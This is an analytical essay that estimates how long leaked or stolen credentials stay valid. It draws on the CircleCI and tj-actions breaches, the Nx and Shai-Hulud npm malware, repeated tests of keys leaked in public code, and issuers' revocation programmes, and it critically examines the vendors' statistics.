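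A decoy key cannot show how many real keys stayed valid, because its owner leaves it in place on purpose. It measures how soon a thief tries a key, but the share of keys still valid depends on how soon owners revoke them. If someone had counted all the decoys stored in CircleCI and the fraction that triggered an alert, we could estimate what share of the stolen keys the attacker tested, but we still wouldn't know how many real keys worked in February.

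CircleCI's own figure is that "fewer than 5 customers" had told it of unauthorised access to their other systems by 13 January. CircleCI acknowledged that it had no way of detecting such access, since an intruder who uses a stolen AWS key leaves traces at AWS. The figure therefore includes only customers who had searched their logs, recognised an intrusion and reported it within nine days of the disclosure. Many customers were still rotating secrets at that point, including the Ministry of Justice, which had 19 days of work left.

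The attacker may have been interested in only a handful of targets, in which case the low figure is close to the true extent of misuse. It would still be little help in estimating how many secrets stayed valid, because a stolen key can work for years without anyone trying it, and a key that an intruder used on 27 December may have stopped working by 5 January. CircleCI also counted customers instead of secrets, much as the Codecov investigators had counted networks.

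## 2019 to 2026: repeated tests of secrets leaked in public code

Anyone can collect keys that developers have published by mistake in public code, test which ones work, and retest them a month or four years later. Outsiders could not do this with the keys stolen from Codecov's or CircleCI's customers, because they had no list of those keys. GitGuardian and Truffle Security have tested tens of thousands of published keys this way, and El Yadmani et al. and Demir et al. have tested smaller numbers.

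Academic researchers made the first large measurement of leaked secrets on GitHub in 2018 and published it in 2019. They revisited each file hourly for a day and then daily. About 6% of the secrets had disappeared after an hour, 12% after a day and 19% after 16 days. No owner had rewritten a project's history, so the removed secrets could still be read in that history. The researchers checked only whether each secret was still in the file, so the 81% that remained after 16 days does not measure how many were still valid.

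Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* describes a later test by Truffle Security that did include validity checks. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, the company collected 10,000 working secrets from GitHub's public feed of new code, and it tested each one daily for 31 days. At the end, 74% were still valid. Most owners who revoked a key did so within three days.

The title overstates the result, because the test ended after a month and could not show that any key was "never" revoked. El Yadmani and colleagues repeat the wording, citing the company for the claim that 74% of leaked secrets are never revoked.

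### GitGuardian's yearly cohorts

The longest series comes from GitGuardian, which scans new public code on GitHub all year round. It keeps the secrets that passed a validity check when it found them and tests them again in later years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) draws on more than 115,000 such secrets. Nearly 70% of those from 2022 still worked in January 2025. When GitGuardian tested the 2022 group again in January 2026, the share was just over 64%. The company published figures for three later groups alongside it:

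| Year of the leak | Age in January 2026 | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 to 4 years | 64% |
| 2023 | 2 to 3 years | 66% |
| 2024 | 1 to 2 years | 70% |
| 2025 | Up to 1 year | 77% |

Out of every 100 working keys leaked in 2022, about 30 had stopped working by January 2025. Another 6, or about 9% of the remaining 70, stopped working during the following year.

Keys are revoked much faster soon after they leak than later on. By January 2026, 23% of the keys leaked in 2025 no longer worked. They had been public for about six months on average, if leaks were spread evenly over the year. At the 2022 group's later pace of 9% a year, only about 4% would have stopped working in six months. GitGuardian had earlier found that just under 10% of exposed secrets stopped working within five days, which fits the same pattern. If the remaining 2022 keys continued to stop working at 9% a year, half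 of them would still be valid in 2033, although two tests are too few to show that the pace will hold.

Alert owners revoke their keys within days, and some issuers automatically cancel keys they find in public. The keys still valid after a year mostly belong to people who never noticed the leak or decided to leave the key active, so few stop working in the year after that. The flattening therefore doesn't mean that individual owners lose interest over time.

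Each row of the table describes different keys, and the mix has changed, so the fall from 77% to 64% over four years, reading from bottom to top, does not reliably show how long a typical key stays valid. According to GitGuardian, cloud credentials made up just under 10% of the still-valid secrets from 2023 and almost 16% of those from 2024, while the share of database credentials fell from over 13% to under 7%. In early 2024, GitHub also began blocking free users by default from publishing code that contained certain recognisable keys, and GitGuardian saw leaks of OpenAI keys drop sharply. Recognisable keys are also the easiest for an issuer to cancel automatically, so the later groups may contain fewer of the keys that would have been cancelled soonest. GitGuardian does not publish the size or make-up of each group, which would be needed to correct for these changes.

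The published figures allow one comparison at equal age. Two to three years after the leak, about 70% of the 2022 keys still worked, against 66% of the 2023 keys. Before the second retest, GitGuardian had written that the problem was getting worse, "with more secrets remaining valid longer after exposure". This comparison suggests a slight improvement instead, though a change in the mix of keys could easily produce a four-point gap.

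The two companies' results don't fit a single curve either. The number of valid keys fell 26% in one month in Truffle Security's GitHub sample, and 23% over an average of about six months in GitGuardian's 2025 group. Both companies took their keys from public code on GitHub, but they may have looked for different kinds of key or waited different lengths of time before the first check.

### GitLab and Bitbucket, six months after a warning

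Truffle Security's newest test covers GitLab and Bitbucket, GitHub's two smaller rivals. Marshall's *Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets* reports more than 17,000 working secrets found in 2025. CyberInsider puts the exact number at 17,430 and reports another 6,212 from a scan of 2.6 million Bitbucket repositories. Truffle Security puts the combined total at more than 22,000 unique secrets, so it probably removed some duplicates. It reported the secrets to their owners and to "partners", apparently the issuers, and when it tested them again six months later, 80.9% were still live.

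GitGuardian detects keys in the year they leak, whereas the GitLab and Bitbucket scans captured all keys that had leaked over 16 years and still worked in autumn 2025. Those scans excluded, for example, a key published in 2015 and revoked the same week. Their results therefore contain a large share of old keys, which owners seldom revoke.

The warnings may have done more good than the 80.9% suggests. About 19% of the keys stopped working in six months, whereas about 4% would have at the rate of GitGuardian's 2022 survivors. Some of the difference must come from recently leaked keys, which disappear faster, and Truffle had no group of unwarned owners for comparison. It also doesn't report how many of its warnings arrived. Truffle wrote in its announcement of a webinar on the study that in most cases developers "simply do not know a secret has leaked" (Truffle Security), which is hard to reconcile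 with a successful campaign of warnings.

Truffle Security found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were roughly four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket, though it does not give the underlying rates. It credits GitHub's partner programme, which scans every public commit (a saved change to the code) for key formats that issuers have registered. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* supports this explanation with an experiment on GitLab. It reports that nobody reacted when its author published his own key there, because GitLab's secret detection is off by default. In a second test with detection on, AWS quarantined the key 22 seconds after publication. This automatic response requires GitLab's most expensive plan.

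Quarantine restricts what an AWS key can do without cancelling it, so a quarantined key can still pass a basic validity check. Counts of live AWS keys may therefore include some that are much less useful to a thief.

Thieves also seem to watch the smaller platforms less closely. Truffle Security placed decoy AWS keys in one public repository each on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. The GitHub decoy drew 43 attempts in an hour and the GitLab decoy drew two, while nobody tried the Bitbucket decoy in 48 hours. One repository per platform is a very small sample, and some scanners recognise and avoid decoys.

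### Fixes that leave the key working

Truffle Security used the projects' histories to work out what developers had done about each leak. Its published percentages have different stated bases:

| What the developer did | Share | Stated base |
|---|---|---|
| Made no attempt at a fix | 63.7% | Developers |
| Overwrote the file | 33% | Repositories with live secrets |
| Removed a secret, then introduced one again | 5.9% | Repositories |
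| Deleted the repository or made it private | 2.3% | "Cases" |
| Rewrote the project's history | 0.9% | "Total cases" |

The shares add up to 105.8%, or 99.9% without the 5.9% for developers who introduced a secret again. The other four rows are therefore probably alternatives within a single group, and the 5.9% overlaps with them, since a developer has to remove a secret before putting it back. There is no row for owners who revoked the key, which suggests that the group contains only secrets that were still live. If so, the 63.7% applies to the 80.9% of secrets that survived, and owners did not try to fix about 52% of all the secrets in the test. Truffle does not say what the percentages are shares of, so this is a reconstruction, but it is consistent with the webinar announcement that "over half" of leaked secrets are never addressed.

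Overwriting the file is the most common failed fix. The developer replaces the key with a placeholder or a reference to a variable, but Git keeps the old version. Leon found that more than half of the keys that owners removed from GitHub during the month of testing still worked. Deleting the whole repository can make matters worse, because the owner may no longer be able to see which key leaked and needs revoking.

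Removed keys can also become public again. El Yadmani and colleagues reported a set of AWS credentials to a government body on 15 April 2024. The credentials gave access to 230 storage folders. The owner hid the file the next day, but it was public again on 22 April, perhaps because an automated system had republished it with the wrong permissions. A month later, the owner had hidden the file again but still had not revoked the credentials.

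Similarly, on the websites that Demir and colleagues monitored, the number of visible keys halved in the first two weeks, then rose from 706 to 1,019 by day 172. The number of working keys kept falling over the same months, so the researchers attributed the rise to accidents rather than neglect. One developer told them he had disguised his keys with simple encodings, mainly to stop scanning tools from flagging them, but anyone who decodes such a key can still use it.

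### Owners whom researchers contacted directly

The two academic studies report a lower still-valid share than Truffle Security does at about the same delay. El Yadmani and colleagues found that 90 of the 160 keys they had reported (56%) still worked five months after they began warning owners. Demir and colleagues found that 660 of 1,175 keys (56%) still worked after 172 days.

The exact match is a coincidence, because the studies reached owners in different ways. El Yadmani and colleagues worked with an incident-response organisation and searched for the right person at each company, using names in the leaked files, LinkedIn and privacy policies. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails, mostly to standard addresses such as security@ and info@, and 58% of them bounced. Their count covers only websites where at least one message was delivered, but nobody knows how many of those messages were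 read.

Both groups of owners ran a website or a cloud account, and many were companies. That may be why they revoked more than the owners on GitLab and Bitbucket, where public code also includes abandoned and personal projects. Neither study had a comparison group of owners who weren't warned, so some of the 44% might have disappeared without a warning.

The website study also shows the early drop more clearly than GitGuardian's yearly figures, because the researchers tested every day for the first two weeks. The number of valid secrets fell by 26% in those 14 days, and owners revoked only 24% of the remainder over the next 158 days.

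Revocation varied widely by type of key. Within two weeks of the warning, owners had revoked 55% of the AWS keys but only one Telegram key and one Bitly key. Sites ranked between 50,000 and 500,000 in popularity revoked keys significantly more often than the biggest or smallest sites. Demir and colleagues suggest that the biggest sites use the same key in more places, which makes it harder to replace, and that the smallest lack the staff. An average across all owners and key types therefore predicts little about a particular set of stolen keys.

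### Applying these figures to a CI breach

The 64% figure, like the 60% in the invented breach, covers only secrets that passed their first test, so it doesn't mean that 64% of all the secrets stolen from a company will work for years. In 2025, GitGuardian found 80,000 secrets on company-run GitLab servers and stores of software images that their owners had left open to the internet. About 10,000 of them worked. If those lasted as well as the 2022 group, about 6,400 would still work after four years, or 8% of the 80,000. That 8% is a minimum, because about 51,000 of the 80,000 were generic secrets, most of which have no validity check. The share can be lower in a breach that exposes mainly short-lived tokens, as with tj-actions in March 2025, where about 1% of the leaked secrets were found valid.

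The owners differ as well. GitGuardian reports that 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year, so many of them were probably students and hobbyists. The secrets they leak differ from those in companies' private code, which are more like the secrets a CI breach exposes. MongoDB credentials made up 18.8% of the service-specific secrets that GitGuardian found in public code in 2024, but 3.9% of those in private code. Telegram tokens made up 6.3% in public code and were almost absent from private code. AWS keys were more common in private repositories, appearing in 8% of them and 1.5% of public ones.

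Many owners of publicly leaked keys may never have read a warning. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million alert emails in 2025 to whoever had published the code. When GitGuardian and Google wrote to 600 organisations about leaked private keys that could be used to impersonate secure websites, fewer than 10% answered. Of the 53 owners who acknowledged a warning from Demir and colleagues, 39 had not known about the leak. CircleCI's customers heard about the breach from a supplier they already dealt with, and some also heard from AWS, so one would expect them to revoke faster than the owners in these studies.

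Other evidence suggests they would be slower, because a key in a company's pipeline is usually in use. GitGuardian reports that secrets are more often valid the closer they are stored to production. In its data, 60% of the cloud credentials in software images worked, compared with 47% of those on GitLab servers. It also reports that teams often do nothing about a leaked key because they fear breaking what depends on it. The CircleCI breach includes examples of both kinds of owner, but no published data shows which effect is larger across thousands of customers.

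GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets have little impact, because they open a test environment or trivial data. It had earlier written that the long-lived keys it finds are keys to live services, not test credentials. One company told Demir and colleagues that it had deliberately left an AWS key in its public web page, because the key could only add records to a single data stream. The company declined to revoke the key, so it counts as still valid.

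But several other owners who had described their exposed keys as harmless did not know that the keys granted wider access. Of the leaked GitHub tokens that GitGuardian examined, 96% allowed changes as well as reading. Among the 119 working GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found on websites, 20 could alter CI workflows and 20 could publish packages, so one leaked token could let an intruder into a pipeline and expose all the secrets it holds.

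GitGuardian and Truffle Security both sell secret scanning, so they benefit when the problem looks large, and some of their headlines overstate it. In one summary heading, GitGuardian turns "64% of valid secrets from 2022" into 64% of all secrets leaked that year, much as Leon's title turned one month into "never". Academic testing provides a partial check on the companies' numbers. Demir and colleagues found that 56% of keys were still valid after about six months, despite a direct warning to their owners. That is well below Truffle's 80.9%, but still more than half. The check is not fully independent, because they found and tested the keys with TruffleHog, Truffle Security's free scanner.

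## March 2025: tj-actions, where about 1% of leaked secrets were found valid

In March 2025 an attacker made hundreds of pipelines run code that publicly printed their secrets. Researchers could read these secrets and test whether they still worked, as they had done with keys that developers published by mistake.

The attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action (a ready-made script that a workflow can call) that lists the files a proposed change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it. Many referred to it by a version tag such as v39, which anyone with write access can move to a different version of the code. At 16:57 UTC on 14 March, the attacker moved all 361 tags to a malicious version, according to Esler's message to a security mailing list, *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (2025). *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026), a study of altered tags,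 explains that every workflow using an existing tag would execute the malicious code on its next run, even if its developers had deliberately chosen one version. Workflows that referred to the code by its hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents, kept running the old version.

The malicious code searched the runner's memory for every value GitHub had marked as secret, encoded the results twice and printed them in the build log. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, discovered the attack when its monitoring tool flagged an unexpected network connection (*Harden-Runner detection*, 2025). Sharma found no evidence that the code sent the secrets to a remote server. GitHub removed the action the next day, at about 10:30 UTC according to Wiz's *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack* (2025) and at 14:00 according to Sharma, so the altered code was available for 17 to 21 hours.

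Anyone can read the build logs of a public repository, so outsiders could decode and count the leaked secrets and check which still worked. This had been impossible after the Codecov and CircleCI breaches.

### From 14,000 repositories to about six working secrets

GitGuardian searched six months of public commits for workflow files that mentioned the action and found about 14,000 repositories. In 70% of the changes it collected, the file did not specify the action's version by hash, so a run during the attack could have executed the malicious code. GitGuardian then fetched the logs of the 1,104 runs that took place during the attack and searched them for the encoded text. It found signs of the attack in 276 runs. In 15 runs, the malicious code had executed but found no secrets to print.

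The logs contained 603 secrets. Of these, 466 (77%) were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for each job, which last 24 hours at most. The other 137 included AWS keys, GitHub personal access tokens (which users create and can last months or years), and credentials for DockerHub, Jira and the US government's hosting service cloud.gov. When GitGuardian tested the leaked secrets, it could verify only 1% as valid.

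Endor Labs, another security company, made a separate count of the repositories involved. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives its figures:

| Stage | GitGuardian | Endor Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the action | About 14,000 repositories over six months | 5,416 repositories during the attack |
| Ran it during the attack | 1,104 runs | 614 repositories |
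| Leaked secrets | About 261 runs | 218 repositories |

The figure of 261 is correct only if the 15 runs without secrets are among the 276. If so, the two companies' results agree well, because a repository could have had more than one affected run. Endor Labs also found that most of the leaked secrets were temporary tokens. Its researcher Henrik Plate told The Hacker News (2025) that the actual impact was smaller than the first reports had suggested. Wiz had found "dozens" of public repositories with sensitive secrets in their logs, but it published that count within days of the attack, while it was still looking.

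SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* cites an estimate of nearly 160,000 dependent projects, counting every project that might have run the malicious code through a chain of other actions. Of the 23,000 repositories that used tj-actions directly, 218 (about 1%) leaked secrets. GitGuardian's 1% is a separate figure, the share of leaked secrets found valid.

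SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought* reports that good security practice had protected all the other repositories, but Endor Labs credited good practice in only some cases. Of the 5,416 repositories it counted, 4,802 avoided the leak because they did not run the action during the attack.

### How many of the 603 could still have worked

One percent of 603 is about six secrets. GitGuardian rounded the percentage, so the number could be from four to nine. The temporary tokens had almost certainly expired before the test, so the working secrets were among the other 137. Six out of 137 is about 4%, and the rounding allows a range of 3% to 7%.

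Some of the 137 were probably of kinds that have no validity check. GitGuardian doesn't give their number, but it has reported elsewhere that 46% of the critical secrets it finds cannot be checked. If the same proportion applied here, there would be 63 uncheckable secrets and 74 checkable ones. Endor Labs' figures suggest an even smaller checkable group, since it found only a "few dozen" credentials for DockerHub, npm and AWS. The third and fourth rows of this table are therefore illustrations:

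| Group | Secrets | Verified as valid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the logs | 603 | About 6 | 1% |
| Everything except temporary tokens | 137 | About 6 | 4% |
| Checkable secrets, if 46% of the 137 had no check | 74 | About 6 | 8% |
| Checkable secrets, if there were only 40 | 40 | About 6 | 15% |

If all 63 uncheckable secrets in the third row still worked, the total would be 69 working secrets, about half of the 137. Nothing published rules out this extreme case. Some of the 137 may never have been credentials, because the malicious code copied every value marked as secret, and developers sometimes store usernames or server addresses that way. Excluding these would raise the share of credentials that still worked.

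The deleted logs could change the result in either direction. By the time of GitGuardian's analysis, the owners of 237 repositories had deleted the logs of 256 runs. GitGuardian puts this at less than a quarter of the total, which fits 256 of the 1,104 runs, so these runs were probably separate from the 276 with visible signs of the attack. If the malicious code had executed in all 256 and found as many secrets per run as in the 276, the deleted logs would have held about 560 more secrets. Owners who deleted a log had noticed the problem, and many had probably revoked their keys, which would put the true share below 1%. But some may have deleted the log and left the key working, as owners of exposed files often do, which could raise it. GitGuardian advised owners to delete the logs immediately and to "consider" rotating the keys.

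GitGuardian tested the secrets within nine days of the leak. Its post is undated, but NIST, the agency that maintains the US database of software vulnerabilities, had linked to it by 23 March. An earlier test would probably have found more working secrets. Wiz, which last updated its account on 17 March, listed valid AWS keys among those it had seen in the logs. A later test of the same secrets would probably have found fewer, since owners rarely reactivate a key they have revoked. GitGuardian does not appear to have published a later test.

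### Why the result is so far from 64%

GitGuardian also produced the 64% figure, which is the share of keys leaked in public code in 2022 that still worked about four years later. The timing makes the gap harder to explain, because more keys should still work after nine days than after four years. In public code, just over 90% of working keys still worked after five days.

Automatic expiry explains a large part of the gap, and its effect can be calculated. Only 137 of the 603 secrets, or 23%, could have outlasted their job by more than a day. Even if every owner had ignored the leak, GitGuardian could not have found more than 23% valid. The 1% is the product of two shares:

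1% ≈ 23% (secrets other than temporary tokens) × 4% (the part of these verified as valid)

If all 137 had worked on the day of the leak and then lasted as long as keys in public code, about 123 (20% of the 603) would still have been valid after five days, and about 88 (15%) after four years. Expiry therefore lowers the expected share still valid at five days from 90% to 20%, but it cannot explain why GitGuardian verified only about six secrets instead of 123.

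The denominator may explain part of this second difference. Every key in the 2022 group had passed a validity check before GitGuardian began tracking it, but nobody appears to have tested all 137 secrets on 14 March. GitGuardian's other results are also low when it divides by everything it finds. It could verify 8.8% of the secrets in public configuration files for MCP (a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools), 12% of those on company-run GitLab servers, and 15% of those in stores of software images. A result of 4% is still lower, but it is much closer to these figures than to 64%.

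Files like those can contain keys revoked years ago, whereas most of the credentials in the tj-actions logs were probably in use. Wiz advised owners that custom secrets were unlikely to have leaked unless a workflow referred to them explicitly. A workflow that depends on an invalid key usually fails until someone replaces it. Many of the 137 therefore probably worked when they leaked and were revoked within days.

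The owners had several reasons to act quickly. StepSecurity warned users on the day of the attack, and Wiz contacted owners whose secrets it had found. In *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), CISA told affected organisations to rotate every exposed secret immediately. Pipelines that called the action also could not download it for several hours on 15 March, which would have alerted even owners who had seen no warning.

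Users of tj-actions could also see exactly which secrets had leaked by opening the log and decoding the text. Codecov's customers had to guess what their pipelines had held two months earlier, and some of CircleCI's customers could not see their old variables. The software company Chainguard wrote a program over the weekend to search public and private logs for leaked secrets, and Esler announced its public release on 19 March.

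Every affected repository had run a pipeline within the same day or so, so most belonged to active projects. Their owners also had little work to do. If the 218 repositories that Endor Labs counted held roughly the 137 long-lived secrets that GitGuardian found, the average was less than one per repository, and many owners had nothing to rotate. By contrast, the Ministry of Justice had to replace every secret on a shared platform after the CircleCI breach.

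The published data cannot separate these influences. GitGuardian did not report validity by type of secret, or compare owners who had received a direct warning with those who had not. It also didn't establish who revoked the keys, and some issuers may have cancelled them without waiting for the owners. Most of the keys that Demir and colleagues reported to website owners still worked two weeks later. This suggests that a warning alone would not have been enough, although those owners had different kinds of key.

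GitGuardian concludes from the 1% and the deleted logs that owners took the recommended steps on time. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because 77% of the secrets would have expired even if nobody had acted, and deleting a log does not revoke the key. Testing the 137 on the first day and again a week later would have shown how much difference the owners made.

A temporary token can still do harm before it expires. GitGuardian notes that printing secrets in logs gave the attacker little chance to collect such tokens in time. But less than two hours before the mass attack, the same attacker had used a different version of the code against agentkit, an open-source project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. That version fetched the job's temporary token, which had permission to change the project. Coinbase removed the vulnerable workflow 87 minutes later and reported no damage. A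 tester checking that token the next day would have recorded it as expired, even if the attacker had used it.

### The token stolen in December

The attack itself depended on a token that its owner had not revoked for more than three months. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the attack to SpotBugs, a tool that checks Java programs for errors.

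On 28 November 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer who was having technical trouble with one of the project's workflows changed it to use a personal access token. The workflow ran on changes proposed by outsiders and gave those runs access to its secrets. Eight days later, on 6 December, the attacker proposed a change to a file that the workflow executed, and the altered file leaked the token.

The attacker first used the token, as far as anyone knows, on 11 March 2025, and then went from project to project:

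1. At 10:50 UTC the attacker used the maintainer's token to invite a newly created account to the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later that account added a malicious workflow on a branch that existed for one second. The workflow copied all the repository's secrets, including a token that belonged to a maintainer of reviewdog, a group of code-review tools.
2. At 18:42 the attacker used the second token to move a version tag of a reviewdog action to malicious code, and restored the tag at 20:31. In between, a pipeline at tj-actions ran the malicious code and leaked the token of the account that maintained changed-files.
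3. On 14 March the attacker used this third token against Coinbase, and then moved all the tags of changed-files.

| Owner of the token | When the attacker stole it | First known use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpotBugs maintainer | 6 December 2024 | 11 March 2025, 10:50 | 95 days |
| reviewdog maintainer | 11 March, 10:52 | 11 March, 18:42 | About 8 hours |
| tj-actions account | 11 March, between 18:42 and 20:31 | By 14 March, 15:10 | Under 3 days |

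Only the owner of the first of these tokens had a realistic chance to prevent the attack by revoking it, because the attacker was using the second within a working day. If the token the SpotBugs maintainer added in November had been limited to 90 days, it would have expired by the end of February, about two weeks before the attacker used it.

The maintainer revoked the token on 21 March, 105 days after the theft, when GitHub reported malicious activity on the account. By then the tj-actions attack had been public for a week. The warnings covered workflows that used tj-actions or reviewdog, so a SpotBugs maintainer had no particular reason to connect them with a change a stranger had proposed in December. The investigators had not made the connection either. Reviewdog's maintainers suspected their practice of automatically giving contributors write access, and Unit 42 did not publish the SpotBugs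 findings until 2 April.

None of the three tokens is among GitGuardian's 603 secrets, because all of them leaked before the mass attack and from other runs. They also cannot be added to the calculation as a sample, since investigators could trace only the stolen tokens that worked. Still, a count limited to one day's logs misses older secrets that an attacker may already hold, and in this case one such secret was enough to start the chain.

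The attacker's reason for waiting 95 days is unknown. Unit 42 suggests the attacker was watching for a valuable target to adopt tj-actions, since Coinbase's project had started using it only on 7 March. Other attackers have used GitHub tokens long after they were stolen. Some of the tokens in a campaign that Wiz tracked from September 2026 came from the Trivy breach six months earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*.

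## August to December 2025: stolen secrets posted in public, and which issuers cancelled them

Three times in late 2025, attackers put malicious code into npm packages, and the code posted much of what it stole in public GitHub repositories. Researchers who copied those repositories before GitHub deleted them could test nearly every leaked secret, on a far larger scale than after the tj-actions attack. The August attack used packages of Nx, a tool for building software. Researchers call the September and November attacks Shai-Hulud.

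### Tests within days of each leak

The Nx packages leaked secrets on 27 August. GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half still worked when it tested them, within a day or so. On 28 August the attackers used some of the working GitHub tokens to make 10,767 of the victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in those repositories, of which 11,168 worked, about ten times as many as in the first set.

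In September, GitGuardian counted 278 leaked secrets and found 37 still valid, most of them GitHub tokens. Half of the 278 were temporary tokens that expired when their jobs ended. Of the other 139, 37 (27%) still worked.

The November attack began on the 24th and was much larger. GitGuardian analysed 20,649 repositories and found 33,185 unique secrets, of which 3,760 were valid.

| Leak | Latest possible test date | Unique secrets | Still valid | Share |
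|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, first leak | 28 August | 2,349 | Over 1,100 | About half |
| Nx, private repositories made public | 29 August | 82,901 | 11,168 | 13% |
| Shai-Hulud, September | 23 September | 278 | 37 | 13% |
| Shai-Hulud, November | 27 November | 33,185 | 3,760 | 11% |

The Nx share is higher partly because of where the malware ran. About 85% of the infected machines were Macs, which suggests they were developers' own computers, where people keep tokens that last for months. In the November attack, only 23% of infections were on developers' machines, according to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025). Pipelines hold many more credentials that expire on their own. GitGuardian also tested the Nx secrets very soon after the theft, before most owners could have heard about it.

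The November share depends heavily on what counts as a secret. The malware ran the TruffleHog scanner on each victim's machine, and the combined results listed about 339,000 unique candidates. Many were false alarms, including a large number of supposed keys for the file-storage service Box that came from a component of the malware. GitGuardian filtered the list with its own software and also searched the victims' environment variables. The 3,760 valid secrets would be about 1% of the unfiltered list.

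Wiz tested the same leak on 1 December, a week after the theft, and reported that over 60% of the npm tokens still worked. This is compatible with GitGuardian's 11%, because that figure's denominator includes old keys, short-lived tokens and secrets with no validity check, while npm tokens at that time were mostly long-lived and had a single issuer that could confirm whether each one still worked. Wiz also found thousands of signed access tokens that expire quickly, of which only 25 were still valid on 1 December.

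### Four weeks later

Wiz tested the November secrets again on 28 December. By then it had data from more than 29,000 repositories and 12,000 machines, which it describes as almost all the victims. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* gives these results:

| Type of secret | Revoked by 28 December | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens | Over 95% | Dozens |
| npm tokens | Over 90% | Roughly a dozen |
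| Cloud credentials | About 50% | Hundreds of long-lived keys |
| AI keys | Low | Over 200, for OpenAI and Gemini |
| Other services and developer tools | Low | Dozens, for Slack, Cloudflare and Airtable |

The first row fits GitGuardian's earlier count of 1,071 working GitHub tokens in November, since 5% of that is 54, which matches "dozens". The cloud figure is close to what Demir and colleagues found on websites, where owners revoked 55% of exposed AWS keys within two weeks of a warning. Wiz gives no percentages for the last two rows, so we can't tell how much lower they are than the cloud row.

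Some of these secrets had been public for much less than a month. After the first day, the malware kept creating 100 to 200 repositories a day until 24 December, mostly through an infected code-editor add-on that stayed installed on developers' machines. These later repositories total 3,000 to 6,000, or 10% to 20% of all those created. Owners of the secrets posted later had less time to revoke them, so the table somewhat understates how many owners would have done so within a full month.

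### GitHub was the host and the issuer

GitHub issued the tokens in the first row, and it owns npm, which issued those in the second. GitHub also hosted the repositories where the malware posted what it stole, so it could read the stolen tokens and cancel them without asking anyone. For a stolen AWS or OpenAI key, someone had to tell the issuer or the owner first.

Owners had particular trouble finding out that their secrets had been posted. When the malware found no GitHub token on a machine, it searched GitHub for an earlier victim's repository, took the token it found there and posted the new victim's secrets under the earlier victim's account. The new victim could search all its own repositories and find nothing, and only someone with a copy of the whole leak could tell it which secrets had been stolen.

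Owners' choices may also explain part of the pattern. Wiz writes that organisations, as well as platforms, were quick to replace tokens for code hosts and slow to replace the rest. Data on GitLab tokens would help separate the two explanations, because GitLab issued the tokens but did not host the leak. GitGuardian found 101 working GitLab tokens in November, but Wiz's table doesn't include them.

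There is a more specific explanation for npm tokens. On 9 December, between Wiz's two tests, GitHub revoked every "classic" npm token, an older long-lived type, as it announced in *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). GitHub had planned this before the attack. Its *npm security update* (2025) set the date as 19 November, five days before the malware began collecting classic tokens. If GitHub had kept to that date, they would all have been useless by then.

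If Wiz's two npm figures have the same denominator, at least 50 of every 100 leaked tokens stopped working between 1 and 28 December. Owners rarely revoke that many in four weeks. In Truffle Security's 2023 test of keys on GitHub, 26% stopped working in a month, so the withdrawal of classic tokens probably caused much of the fall. Wiz does not report how many of the leaked tokens were classic, and GitHub may have cancelled some individually before 9 December. The withdrawal did not affect "granular" tokens, the newer type with narrower permissions, so the dozen or so still working on 28 December must have been granular.

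### How a found key reaches its issuer

GitHub runs a programme through which other issuers can learn of keys in public code. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* and GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* describe the procedure:

1. An issuer gives GitHub a search pattern for each type of key it wants to protect, and a web address that can receive reports.
2. GitHub searches public repositories and public npm packages for the pattern. If a credential has two parts, such as an identifier and a secret, GitHub reports it only when both are in the same file.
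3. GitHub sends the issuer the key, its type and usually the address of the page that contains it.
4. The issuer can check GitHub's digital signature on the report to rule out a fake, and then checks whether the key is real.
5. The issuer decides whether to revoke the key, issue a new one or contact the owner.

GitHub recommends treating every key it reports as compromised, but leaves the issuer to decide whether to cancel it. Hutchings (2019) wrote that reports arrive within seconds, and listed npm, Slack, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud among the issuers already receiving them. Six years later, Wiz still found working Slack tokens and hundreds of working cloud keys, so receiving these reports doesn't guarantee that an issuer will cancel leaked keys.

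The procedure can also fail at the second step. The Nx malware encoded its data twice in base64, a way of writing any file as plain letters and digits, and a pattern for a GitHub token doesn't match the encoded version. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* shows that GitHub can now recognise some types of key in base64, including AWS access keys, but not others. The encoding probably explains why GitHub tokens were the most common working secrets in the Nx leak, even though GitHub automatically revokes its own tokens when someone publishes them, according to its *Token expiration and revocation*. The November malware likewise relied on finding working tokens in repositories that had already been public for hours or days.

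Anyone who decodes such a file can now submit the GitHub tokens in it to GitHub, which accepts them through an open interface without asking who the sender is and revokes any that are valid. A researcher with the whole leak could submit every GitHub token in it. Wiz does not report whether anyone did this in December.

Some other issuers had no reports from GitHub to act on. Wiz named Airtable and Cloudflare keys among those that were still valid. GitHub does not report Airtable's keys to Airtable, and it started reporting three types of Cloudflare credential to Cloudflare only in April 2026, as GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026) announced.

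### What each issuer does with the report

Issuers that do learn of a leaked key respond in different ways. Their rules appear in Atlassian's *API tokens are revoked automatically when used in public spaces*, Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices*, Google's *Troubleshooting guide* for its Gemini models and OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety*. Liu and Martucci (2024) announced a change for Google's cloud service, effective June 2024, in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*.

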